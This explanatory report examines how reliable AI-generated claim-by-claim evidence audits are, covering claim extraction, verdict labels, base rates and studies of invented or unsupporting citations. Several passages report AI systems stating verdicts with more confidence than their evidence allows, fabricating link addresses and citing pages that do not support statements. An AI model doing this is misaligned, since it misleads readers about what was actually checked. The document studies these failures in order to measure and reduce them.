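# How far AI-generated claim-by-claim evidence audits can be trusted in forecasting and strategy research

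## What an AI evidence audit does

In an AI evidence audit, a language model divides a report, essay or forecast into separate claims, looks for evidence on each, and gives each a verdict such as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Many audits add a confidence figure and a link to the evidence. Researchers in AI forecasting and AI strategy have begun to run these audits on influential writing in their field, including *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on the path to superintelligence. Tools such as RoastMyPost offer similar checks to anyone with a draft.

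### One record

The Longterm Wiki is an experimental reference site on AI and the long-term future. Language models write and check its pages, which makes it a convenient example here, though a poor authority. One page describes Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. In April 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model that is now more than a year old, checked a footnoted passage about AI 2027 on that page. It returned the verdict "partial" with 85% confidence.

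The passage credited Romeo Dean, another member of the AI 2027 team, with supplements to the scenario on compute and security. The footnote cited *About Us*, a page where the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario, lists its staff and contributors. Haiku's objections concerned credit and dating. The page gives no release date, but that gap is trivial because nobody disputes when AI 2027 came out. The page also doesn't mention Dean's supplements, which is a real mismatch between claim and citation. Haiku overlooked that the page names Dean, Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen as the four people who wrote the scenario's content. It says the blogger Scott Alexander "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style", and readers may disagree about whether that makes Alexander a co-author.

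A reader who sees only "partial, 85%" learns none of this, because the label would look the same if the passage had named entirely the wrong authors.

In a second record from the same site, Longterm Wiki's *Claude Sonnet 4* (2026), Haiku supplied a detail that it had not found in the source. The claim was the web address of Wikipedia's article on that model. Haiku looked at the model's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found that one Wikipedia article exists but did not find its full address. It reasoned that the address follows Wikipedia's usual pattern and returned "confirmed" at 95%. In the earlier record, it had marked the passage down for a missing detail. The difference is defensible, because a web address follows from a convention and the authorship of a supplement does not, but nobody could work out that reason from the two labels.

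### From document to summary

Current AI evidence audits roughly follow a sequence that predates today's chatbots. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divided the research of the time into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and justifying it. Many current audits also add a confidence figure and a summary of the whole document.

Claim extraction turns running text into a list of statements that a checker can examine one at a time. Designers disagree about how finely to divide the text. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers that extracts only sentences with citations. If a sentence reports the accuracy of one system and the speed of another, with a reference for each, the tool splits it into two claims. It also rewrites sentences whose pronouns would be unclear out of context. *DeepFact*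 (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) covers reports by deep-research systems, which are language models that search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. It keeps each sentence whole and gives the checker the entire report as context, because splitting sentences introduces errors. Whatever the method, a statement left off the list gets no verdict, and readers of the audit will rarely notice that it is missing.

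The search stage starts from a claim and ends with a set of documents or passages. The most important factor at this stage is where the checker may look. The tool that Mocan and colleagues built opens only the cited paper. The checker in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing deep-research reports, opens the cited links first and then searches more widely, within a fixed limit, if the links do not settle the matter. The verifier that Huang and colleagues built begins on the open web. It writes several queries, summarises the documents it finds, and then uses follow-up questions to recover details from each document that the summary dropped. If the evidence still looks thin and some budget remains, it repeats the process. A finding of "no evidence" can therefore mean that the evidence does not exist, or only that the budget ran out.

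The audit next compares the claim with the source passages and judges whether each passage matches the claim, falls short of it, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. In practice, audits often combine this stage with the verdict. In RefVerifier's default mode, the model reads the full cited paper, selects the relevant passages and issues the label in a single call. The passages are still worth keeping as a separate output because a person can check them quickly. Mocan and colleagues let the reviewer click on a snippet to see the highlighted lines in the original PDF.

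The verdict stage turns that judgement into one label from a short list, which differs between systems. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing deep-research systems, uses "Right", "Wrong" and "Unknown" in its prompt. The main difficulty is labelling sentences that are partly right.

| System | Labels | Treatment of a partly right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Mocan and colleagues | supported, partially supported, not supported, not enough information | partially supported, if the fault is a minor overstatement, a missing nuance or a shift in scope |
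| Huang and colleagues | supported, inconclusive, contradictory | the whole sentence takes the label of its faulty part |
| *DeepResearchEval* | right, wrong, unknown | wrong if a part is inaccurate, unknown if a part defies verification |

A sentence like the one about Dean is mostly right but includes one detail that is missing from the source. If the checker finds nothing beyond the cited page, the first scheme would probably label the sentence "partially supported", the second "inconclusive" and the third "unknown". Counts of failed claims from different tools therefore can't be compared until someone has matched their labels.

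Models also seem to choose the middle label too often. Mocan and colleagues ran their tool, using the model gpt-5.6-terra, on eight manuscripts and compared its verdicts with a human annotator's. The two agreed on 71% of 118 claims. In 25 cases, most of the disagreements, the tool chose "partially supported" and the annotator chose "supported". This was a small test of one recent model, but Haiku's "partial" verdict on the Lifland page seems to be another example.

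In the confidence step, the model assigns a number to the verdict based on the verdict and its evidence. The natural reading of "partial, 85%" is that the model assigns an 85% probability to "partial" being the right label. It cannot mean that the passage is 85% likely to be true, because the number applies to the verdict rather than the claim. Readers have to infer this themselves. The Longterm Wiki record on Claude Sonnet 4, for example, shows "95% confidence" without defining it.

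Last, the summary turns the list of verdicts into an overall judgement, in words or as a score. A tally alone is a bad summary because it doesn't show how much the errors matter. "Forty-one of 48 claims supported" could mean seven wrong dates or seven wrong premises. Wu and colleagues don't use a tally or give verification a separate score. Their checker returns each finding, with any limits it could not resolve, to the part of the assessment it was requested for.

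### Four questions behind one verdict

A label like "partial" can be an answer to any of these questions:

- Does the cited source exist?
- Does the source support the claim?
- Is the claim true?
- Does the document's conclusion follow?

The claim about Dean's supplements is true, but the page cited for it doesn't support it. The page exists but never mentions the supplements. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) and *Compute Forecast* (2025) are both on the AI 2027 website, each with the byline "Romeo Dean" and the date April 2025. Who wrote them doesn't affect anything a biography of Lifland might conclude about his forecasting. The right response to the audit's verdict of "partial" is to replace the footnote. Someone who read the verdict as a judgement on whether the passage was true might have deleted a correct sentence.

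The opposite case, in which a source exists and supports the claim word for word but is wrong, is more dangerous because the audit finds no problem. Huang and colleagues criticise citation checking because the source may be out of date, disputed or cherry-picked, and a checker that never looks beyond it can't detect this. Mocan and colleagues recall a case that the researcher Steven Greenberg traced, in which an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority from repeated citation alone. A tool that compares each paper only with the paper it cites could have marked many of those citations as supported. Mocan and colleagues acknowledge that their own tool has this limit, since it judges whether the author's chosen source supports the statement, not whether the wider evidence does.

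Readers of a forecast most want to know whether its conclusion follows, which is the question a list of verdicts is least suited to answer. The AI Futures Project pays critics of AI 2027 $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast so that they would have written the scenario substantially differently. A document's conclusion can survive many errors of the first kind, and it can rest on a faulty inference even when every cited fact is right.

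RefVerifier keeps the first two answers separate. It looks up each reference in scholarly databases and marks it as validated, unvalidatable (an unpublished manuscript, for instance) or suspicious. It then labels whether the source supports the claim. Another column for whether the claim is true would have removed most of the ambiguity in the Lifland record.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

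A miss is a false or unsupported claim that the audit passes as sound, and a false alarm is a sound claim that it marks as wrong. Both depend on which question the verdict is supposed to answer, so an error rate is nearly meaningless unless that question is stated. For example, Haiku's doubt about Dean's supplements was correct if it was checking the footnote, but a false alarm if it was checking the facts.

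How much a warning from an audit is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of claims in the document that are false before any checking. Write $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the share of false claims that the audit misses, and $f$ for the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Then the share of flags that are deserved is

$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m)+(1-b)f}.$$

Suppose a checker that misses 20% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones audits a document with 200 claims. If 5% of the claims are false, the checker catches eight of the ten false claims and also flags 19 of the 190 sound ones, so only 8 of its 27 flags, or 30%, are correct. If 30% are false, it catches 48 of the 60 false claims and wrongly flags 14 of the 140 sound ones. Now 77% of its flags are correct, but it misses 12 false claims instead of two. With the same checker, a flag is therefore more likely to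 be correct when more of the document's claims are false, but an unflagged claim is also more likely to be false.

Few measured error rates exist for this kind of writing. Huang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the test claims in their deep-research reports were unsupported, excluding errors they had inserted themselves. That figure probably overstates the share of false claims in a whole report of that type, because the team sampled claims that looked important and risky, and "unsupported" includes claims on which the evidence was inconclusive. A carefully edited forecast may well contain a smaller share of false claims. Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027 before publication, according to the AI Futures Project. If their review removed many of the errors, a larger share of the claims flagged by an audit should be false alarms than in an audit of a fresh machine-written report.

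### Why researchers want them

The main reason to use such imperfect checkers is to save labour. Huang and colleagues point out that a single deep-research report may contain hundreds of claims, and that verifying just one can take an expert hours. Their own benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, which were only a selection of those in its 20 reports. That averages about 25 minutes a claim, including repeat rounds of checking.

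Machines are far faster than people, at least on the narrower versions of the job. Mocan and colleagues timed their tool on papers with 28 to 174 claims each. It took a median of 11 minutes per paper, much of it spent fetching references. Searching the wider literature costs more. Using GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, the verifier built by Huang and colleagues cost about $1.16 per claim, or $0.21 when it handled claims in groups of ten, with some loss of accuracy. At those rates, a report with 300 claims would cost roughly $350 or $63. Prices for the models of late 2026 will differ, but either sum is small compared with the cost of a week of a specialist's time.

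Forecasting and strategy research is also hard to check because hardly anyone specializes in all of it. The supplements to AI 2027 alone cover chip production, the security of AI companies and the hacking abilities of AI systems. Huang and colleagues observe that checking becomes substantially harder even slightly outside an expert's own field. A chip analyst can check the compute figures but has to take much of the security material on trust, and a security expert has the reverse problem. An audit gives both of them a first pass over the parts they cannot judge, with links they can follow, so they can spend their limited time on the claims the forecast depends on.

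## Choosing and wording the claims to be checked

If the list of claims omits a shaky premise, or states it in a form that is easier to defend, searching for evidence afterwards will not reveal the problem.

The usual way of making the list began as a way of scoring chatbots. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke chatbot-written biographies into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and counted how many Wikipedia supported:

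$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{atomic facts that the source supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in the text}}$$

Min and colleagues checked individual facts rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time, but the formula's assumptions matter more now because many later tools inherited them. These assumptions are that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions, whereas an essay on AI strategy meets none of them.

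There is still a good case for splitting claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how, when a model judges a three-part claim as a whole, strong support for two parts can outweigh a contradiction of the third. But *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped only when each part came with its own evidence. Reusing the whole claim's evidence for every part could make results worse.

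Splitting can also strip out context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One older method splits this into fragments, the first of which gives the population without the date or the exclusion. Another keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year would fail the entire claim. TriQua keeps the core fact, attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, and grades each separately. On 157 biographies, its scores were 4–10% closer to human scores than those of the whole-sentence method. The gain is modest, and biographies contain few of the conditions and hedges common in forecasts.

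### Claimify, step by step

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a claim extraction method from Microsoft Research. Claimify handles one sentence at a time, with neighbouring sentences as context.

The model first selects. It drops a sentence with nothing verifiable in it, trims one that is partly verifiable, and keeps the rest. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars" should lose the word "iconic". Newer models still make mistakes here. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for deep-research reports, GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 79 out of 100 at separating claims that need outside evidence from those that don't. (F1 falls both when a model lets the wrong items in and when it leaves the right ones out.)

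Next the model checks each sentence for ambiguity. Phrases may be unclear, as in "They will update the policy next year", where almost every phrase could refer to several things, or the grammar may allow two readings. If a group of readers, given the context, would probably not agree on one reading, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This happened to 3.2% of sentences with GPT-4o and 5.4% with the worst of three models. An audit should show readers the discarded sentences, because it is useful to know that a premise is too ambiguous to interpret.

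The last step splits the sentence and adds whatever context each claim needs to stand alone. The model puts words it inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets are very useful because they let a person quickly see what the model added. Metropolitansky and Larson set no target for how finely to split. Splitting a sentence about plastic bag bans in two states could produce claims as basic as "California exists".

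To test Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson ran it on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They measured three things:

- **Entailment:** whether each claim follows from the source text. It did for 99.0% of claims.
- **Coverage:** whether the verifiable pieces of a sentence reach the list. Claimify captured 87.6% of them, so about one in eight went missing. A stricter rival, VeriScore, captured only 56.1%. Without the selection step, Claimify's F1 for including the right pieces and excluding the wrong ones fell from 83.7 to 54.4.
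- **Context:** whether the claim's wording leaves out anything that would change the verdict.

The context test checks whether an extracted claim omits context that could change the verdict. For example, John Smith might defend government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extracted claim might be "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false. To detect such omissions, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searched for evidence on both the original and the fuller version, and compared the results.

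About 80.5% of the claims Claimify extracted kept enough context to be checked reliably, against 78–79% for its rivals. With Google as the search engine, 6.5% of Claimify's claims had support as extracted but not with their full context, so an audit would wrongly pass them. Another 5.0% had support only with their full context, so an audit would wrongly flag them. In the remaining 7.9%, both versions had support, but the evidence for the extracted claim did not support the one with full context.

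Today's models would probably do better than the 2024 version of GPT-4o, but Copilot's answers are likely easier material than a strategy essay.

Claimify can also leave claims undated. It may extract "The unemployment rate decreased in California" without adding a time period, because the sentence contains no ambiguous phrase. This is a serious problem for writing about AI. An essay from early 2024 that describes what models can do will look wrong to a checker that searches today's web, unless each claim includes the essay's date.

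### A forecast split badly, then well

Take this sentence from an imaginary essay:

> If spending on AI chips keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2023, there is about a 60% chance that some lab will automate most of its research by the end of 2028.

| Split | Claim on the list | What might happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Spending on AI chips keeps doubling every year. | Contradicted, because an analyst expects slower growth |
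| Bad | Some lab will automate most of its research. | Supported, because several experts expect this eventually |
| Bad | This will happen by the end of 2028. | Contradicted, because other forecasters give later dates |
| Bad | There is a 60% chance. | Unknown, because there is nothing to search for |
| Good | Spending on AI chips has doubled every year since 2023. | Supported or contradicted by spending figures |
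| Good | [The author gives] about a 60% chance that some lab will automate most of its research by the end of 2028, if spending on AI chips keeps doubling every year [until then]. | Cannot be checked yet; comparable with other forecasts that share its condition and date |

The author asserted none of the four statements in the bad split. The split also omits the doubling since 2023, the one fact that a checker could settle today.

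If spending levels off in 2027 and no lab has automated most of its research by the end of 2028, an auditor in 2029 who sees only the claim "some lab will automate most of its research by the end of 2028" will mark it contradicted. If the claim includes the condition that spending keeps doubling, the right verdict is that the forecast was not tested. Even if spending had kept doubling, one failure would not contradict a forecast that included a 40% chance of failure. The good split still includes the phrase "most of its research", which has no agreed meaning, so the ambiguity step should flag it.

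Losing a detail often does less harm in ordinary factual prose than in a forecast. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) accepts "The Fed raised interest rates in March" as a faithful simplification of a sentence that also gave the size of the rise, and the shorter, weaker statement does follow from the longer one. But removing "if" or "60%" from a forecast leaves a bolder statement than the author made. Anyone who spot-checks a list of claims should first check whether words like these have been dropped.

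### List first, or the whole text at once

Claimify writes out its claims before anyone checks them. The alternative is to give a model the whole document and ask it to find the errors. ZeroPath's *OpenErrata* (2026), a browser extension, does this for posts on LessWrong (a forum with a lot of writing on AI risk), Substack and other sites. In a single call, the model reads the post, picks out claims, searches the web and ties each verdict to a span of text. The extension underlines the span in red if the model judges the claim wrong. Its developer chose this design because a claim's meaning often depends on the surrounding paragraphs, and because one call means less back-and-forth with the model.

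The first reason is strong, judging by the problems of a tool with the opposite design. QURI's *Announcing RoastMyPost* (December 2025) describes a tool that cuts a post into chunks and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 check most of them separately. One user complained that it flagged a sentence in the introduction as unsupported, though most of the post supported it. Another, commenting on the LessWrong version of the announcement, had quoted a passage from AI 2027, and the fact checker treated OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, as one the user believed was real. The developer replied that the checkers have trouble telling genuine claims from parts of a fictional scenario, and attributed many of the fact checker's mistakes to chunking. A final step that has access to the full post removes some of the bad comments, but QURI says the false positive rate is still significant.

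A model that reads a whole post at once can miss errors. OpenErrata's developer found that a second run on the same post often turned up other real errors. A single pass therefore finds only some of a post's errors, and unless the model lists the claims it examined, readers can't tell which ones it checked. A one-pass system may also have to search for evidence before it has worded its claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) handles this by using every sentence as a search query and pooling the results, but a sentence full of pronouns makes a poor query.

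An audit that someone will rely on should probably combine the two designs. One call reads the whole document and lists the claims, then a separate call checks each claim with the document included in its input. This costs more to run than either design alone.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Some claims are clear but have no public evidence to test them against. This is common in writing about AI, much of which relies on what developers report about their own models. In *From Claim to Check* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate such reports using only the information released with them. Chaudhury audited 61 claims from 16 public disclosures by 12 model developers, using a custom six-field reproducibility rubric, and found that only 21% (about 13) were directly verifiable.

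The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the setting where the developer ran the evaluation. Careful extraction can expose ambiguous wording but cannot supply missing details of the protocol.

The 21% is a rough figure. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the share in similar disclosures could plausibly lie between 13% and 33%, and a different rubric would give a different number. Nor does the figure estimate how many claims are false. An audit that searches the wider web might settle some of the remaining claims, such as by finding an independent evaluator's results. Still, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* found a similar shortage with a different method. Of 412 claims from model cards and evaluation reports, 38.1% were well supported on a three-point scale. For safety claims, which strategy writers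 probably care about most, the share was 26.3%.

An audit therefore needs separate labels for "inconclusive" and "cannot be checked". "Inconclusive" should mean that the checker found relevant evidence, but it was thin or mixed. "Cannot be checked" should come with a reason, because the reader's next step depends on it. If the test data are private, the reader can ask the developer. If the event lies in the future, the reader has to wait, and if the wording is too vague, the author has to fix it. Claims that rest on private data may still be checkable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that reviewers examine sensitive evidence in confidence and publish a statement of what they covered.

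OpenErrata has no such label. It marks only claims with concrete evidence against them and leaves disputed or ambiguous ones unmarked, which is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms. But readers can't tell whether an unmarked sentence passed a check, couldn't be checked, or was never checked.

### How easy claims raise the score

Leaving uncheckable claims out of the total can make an essay look more accurate than it is. Suppose an essay makes 100 claims. Sixty are easy ones about dates, names and quotations, and 57 of those are right. The other 40 concern unpublished results or people's motives, and 24 of those are right, so the true share is 81%. An audit that settles all the easy claims but only ten of the hard ones, six of them right, will report 63 out of 70, or 90%, even though all its verdicts are correct.

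An author can also exploit this bias on purpose. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, asked a chatbot to repeat obvious facts about the footballer Adil Rami in different words, and its answer included the claim that Rami "is a player in a football league". They found that models trained to write like this can easily score over 80% without conveying anything of substance. They propose removing claims that another claim already implies and giving more weight to surprising ones. That would help with padding, but it could give too little weight to a forecast's most important assumption if nobody in the field finds that assumption surprising.

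The way a text is split into claims can change its score, even when no one is cheating. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the same biographies received different scores depending on how the software split them. In an essay, a background sentence with six names and dates can become six supported claims, while the assumption the argument depends on counts as one. The score also depends on which claims a tool can check. RoastMyPost's forecast checker handles only yes-or-no forecasts with a percentage attached, which QURI admits are fairly rare in blog posts, so it skips a prediction worded as "likely by 2030".

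A more honest report on the imaginary essay would read "63 supported, 7 contradicted, 30 could not be checked", which would mean that between 63% and 93% of the claims are true.

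## Whether the cited sources exist and support the claims

The link that an evidence audit attaches to a verdict is useful only if it passes three tests. The link test checks that it leads to a real page, the subject test checks that the page is about the claim's subject, and the support test checks that something on the page supports the claim. They run in that order because nobody can judge the content of a page that doesn't exist, and each takes more effort than the last. Software can run the link test in a second or so, and a person can run the subject test at a glance. The support test requires reading the page, so a busy reader is most likely to skip it.

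Most measurements of citation accuracy come from chatbots and deep-research systems rather than from audits. They still apply because an audit gets its citations in much the same way, through a model's built-in web search, which is a separate source of error. When an audit checks a machine-written report, both the report's citations and the audit's own can be nonexistent or fail to support the claims.

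### Counting the failures

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, count citation failures with a pair of grids. Each has a row for every statement in an answer and a column for every source the answer lists. In the citation grid, $C_{ij}$ is 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and 0 otherwise. In the support grid, $S_{ij}$ is 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$, whether or not the statement cites it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement:

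$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}$$

The share of unsupported statements depends only on whether any listed source supports a statement, not on which source the statement cites:

$$\text{unsupported share} = \frac{\text{relevant statements that no listed source supports}}{\text{all relevant statements}}$$

The word "relevant" excludes filler such as "That's a great question!" An imaginary answer about a new data centre lists three sources: a planning application (A), a news story (B) and an analyst's note (C).

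| Statement | Cites | Supported by | Accurate citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will draw 900 megawatts. | A | A | 1 of 1 |
| It will open in 2027. | A, B | B | 1 of 2 |
| Its owner has ordered 400,000 chips. | B | C | 0 of 1 |
| It will be the largest in Europe. | C | none | 0 of 1 |
| Construction began in May. | none | A | no citations |

Two of the five citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 40%. One of the five statements lacks support, so the unsupported share is 20%. The two measures diverge partly because a listed source supports the statement about the chip order, but the statement cites the wrong one. Citing less can also raise citation accuracy, because the measure leaves out uncited statements such as the start date. Neither number measures whether the statements are true.

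### Links to pages that never existed

Invented links were an early and obvious fault of AI search. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools sometimes made up links, even though Google returned each original article within its first three results. The products tested are now several generations old.

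*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) describes a much larger test. The researchers collected more than 200,000 links from AI answers and requested each page automatically. When a request failed, they looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

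Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5–18% of links were dead, including 3–13% that had probably never existed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the lowest rate of invented links (3.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode the highest (13.3%). These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the figures for them cover only about 23,000 of the links studied. For most of the rest, which came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Rao and colleagues report only the share of dead links, from 4.2% for Gemini to 9.4% for Claude. The rate also varied by subject, and 17.4% of Claude's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

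Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research systems invent a larger share of their links than ordinary AI search does, 10.7% against 4.8%. That comparison covers only two deep-research systems, and Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of their links. OpenAI's deep-research system invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models, so the difference may come mostly from Gemini.

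The claim that the reported rates of invented links are lower bounds is doubtful, because a real page that the archive never saved would count as invented and push the rate up. The split between stale and invented links is still informative. None of the dead links from four OpenAI search models had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were making up plausible addresses instead of copying them from search results. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep-research system had once worked, and a reader can often recover such pages from the archive.

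The remedy is simple. Rao and colleagues wrote a tool called urlhealth, 83 lines of Python, that a model can call while it writes. The tool requests a page and returns one of four labels:

- live
- dead, if the page is missing but the archive has a copy
- probably hallucinated, if the page is missing and the archive has no copy
- unknown, if the site blocks the request or gives an unclear response

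The model then replaces the dead links and checks again. On 435 questions, the share of dead links in final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of links were still dead because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds.

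Between 10% and 20% of links came back as unknown, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block bots. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 such links in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked, so an audit shouldn't treat "unknown" as a failure.

Because the fix is so easy, invented links in an audit from late 2026 are hard to excuse. But the experiment measured only whether links worked. A model told to replace a dead link will find a live one, and if the new page doesn't support the statement either, the citation will look more convincing even though the statement is still unsupported.

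### Real pages that don't support the statement

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, ran all three tests on reports by 14 models. They gave each model the same research agent with web search, set it questions from two public benchmarks, and used software to pair each sentence with its citations. A language model judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence. They call the support score "factual accuracy", but it is what the formula above calls citation accuracy, since a page can support a false statement. This is how seven of the 11 closed models did:

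| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 had more than 94% working links and more than 80% relevant pages, but their support scores ranged from 39% to 77%. The three open models had lower support scores, from 24% to 51%, and produced a report with valid citations for only 17–40% of questions. The gap between relevance and support was most striking for GPT-5.4, whose links nearly always led to a real page on the right subject but failed to support the statement about half the time.

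These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the table gives little reason to expect their successors to cite better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored far below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2. Only Sonnet improved between versions, from 51.8% to 58.7%. Each model may also have answered only about 30 questions. The paper mentions 130, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% can't come from 130 attempts and fit 30 exactly.

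Citations supported the claims less often when models were allowed to search more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls (searches and other actions) from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 46% when the limit rose from 2 to 10, then drifted down to 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 80% to 58%. The shares of links that worked and pages that were relevant stayed above 92% throughout. The scores at two calls probably rest on very few citations, so the first drop is less certain than the later decline.

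Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models become worse at matching facts to the pages they came from as the number of pages grows. Their method may also explain part of the fall. The judge compared each sentence with one cited page at a time. If a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, neither page supports all of it, and both citations can fail. A model that reads more pages will probably write more such sentences.

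A later study, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026), located the point where citations go wrong in three open-source deep-research systems. In these systems, several AI agents pass notes to one another. One agent searches, another writes notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The study compared each agent's output with what that agent had received, so it could separate new mistakes from inherited ones.

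Agents that summarised a single document had faults in 1–15% of sentences. But in AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together had faults in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that the orchestrator's input didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a dropped link or an incomplete set of sources.

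So when a claim fails the support test, the evidence was often somewhere in the system's notes and the system lost the link to it. The claim may only need a better source, as with the footnote about Dean's supplements. Other failures come from smoothing, where a system states a conclusion more firmly or broadly than its evidence allows. Hirsch and colleagues tried telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information and giving it the original snippets instead of another agent's notes. These repairs raised the share of claims that their citations supported by a modest five percentage points or so, in systems that ran on GPT-5-era or smaller models.

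### The same problem in consumer products

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine AI search and deep-research products through the web pages the public uses. The results describe those products as of 27 August 2025. Citation accuracy in the deep-research products ranged from about 40% to 80%. GPT-5's deep-research mode led with 79%, while GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%. The same model can therefore cite well or badly depending on the software around it, so naming only the model used for an audit leaves out important information.

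The reported shares of unsupported statements range even more widely, from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep-research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures need some caution because, for three of the seven systems in that table, the shares of relevant and unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this, and a mix-up in the table seems more likely than a coincidence. The citation accuracy figures look more reliable, although the paper gives Gemini's as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

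A long list of sources was a poor sign of quality. You.com's deep-research mode listed an average of 57 sources per answer but left about two-thirds uncited. A third of Gemini's listed sources would have been enough to support every statement that had any support.

### Why the figures differ

The failure rates for AI citations in these audits range from 3% to 60%, and much of the gap comes from differences in what was tested. The 3–13% from Rao and colleagues covers only pages that probably never existed, and a citation can pass that test and still fail the other two. Rao and colleagues also mention a benchmark that found citation accuracy of 78–94%, but the benchmark assumed that every cited page was available.

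The audits also differ in how they treat paywalls. If a publisher blocks the checker, Onweller and colleagues count the link as broken, Rao and colleagues don't count it as dead, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues drop the source from the calculation. The last audit dropped about 15% of its links this way. This may have inflated the share of statements it found unsupported, since a statement whose only support was behind a paywall would seem to have none.

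A third difference is how much text a citation is taken to cover. When a link comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it. Human writers often intend this, but a model's link may belong only to the last sentence, and the earlier ones then fail because they are checked against a page that was not cited for them. The relevance judge was also given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the support judge had the same limit, which the paper leaves unclear, it would have failed statements whose evidence came further down.

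Then there are the judges themselves.

| Audit | Judge | Check on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | web request and archive lookup | browser test of 600 links labelled unknown |
| Onweller and colleagues | language model | people reviewed 50–100 judgements; no agreement rate given |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | language model, by default GPT-5 | correlation of 0.62 with people on 100 support judgements |
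| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences |

If the judge and the people each passed half of the citations, a correlation of 0.62 would mean they disagreed on about 19 out of 100. The 76% from Hirsch and colleagues is a little better than it sounds, because the judge had to choose among six labels and the human annotators didn't always agree with one another.

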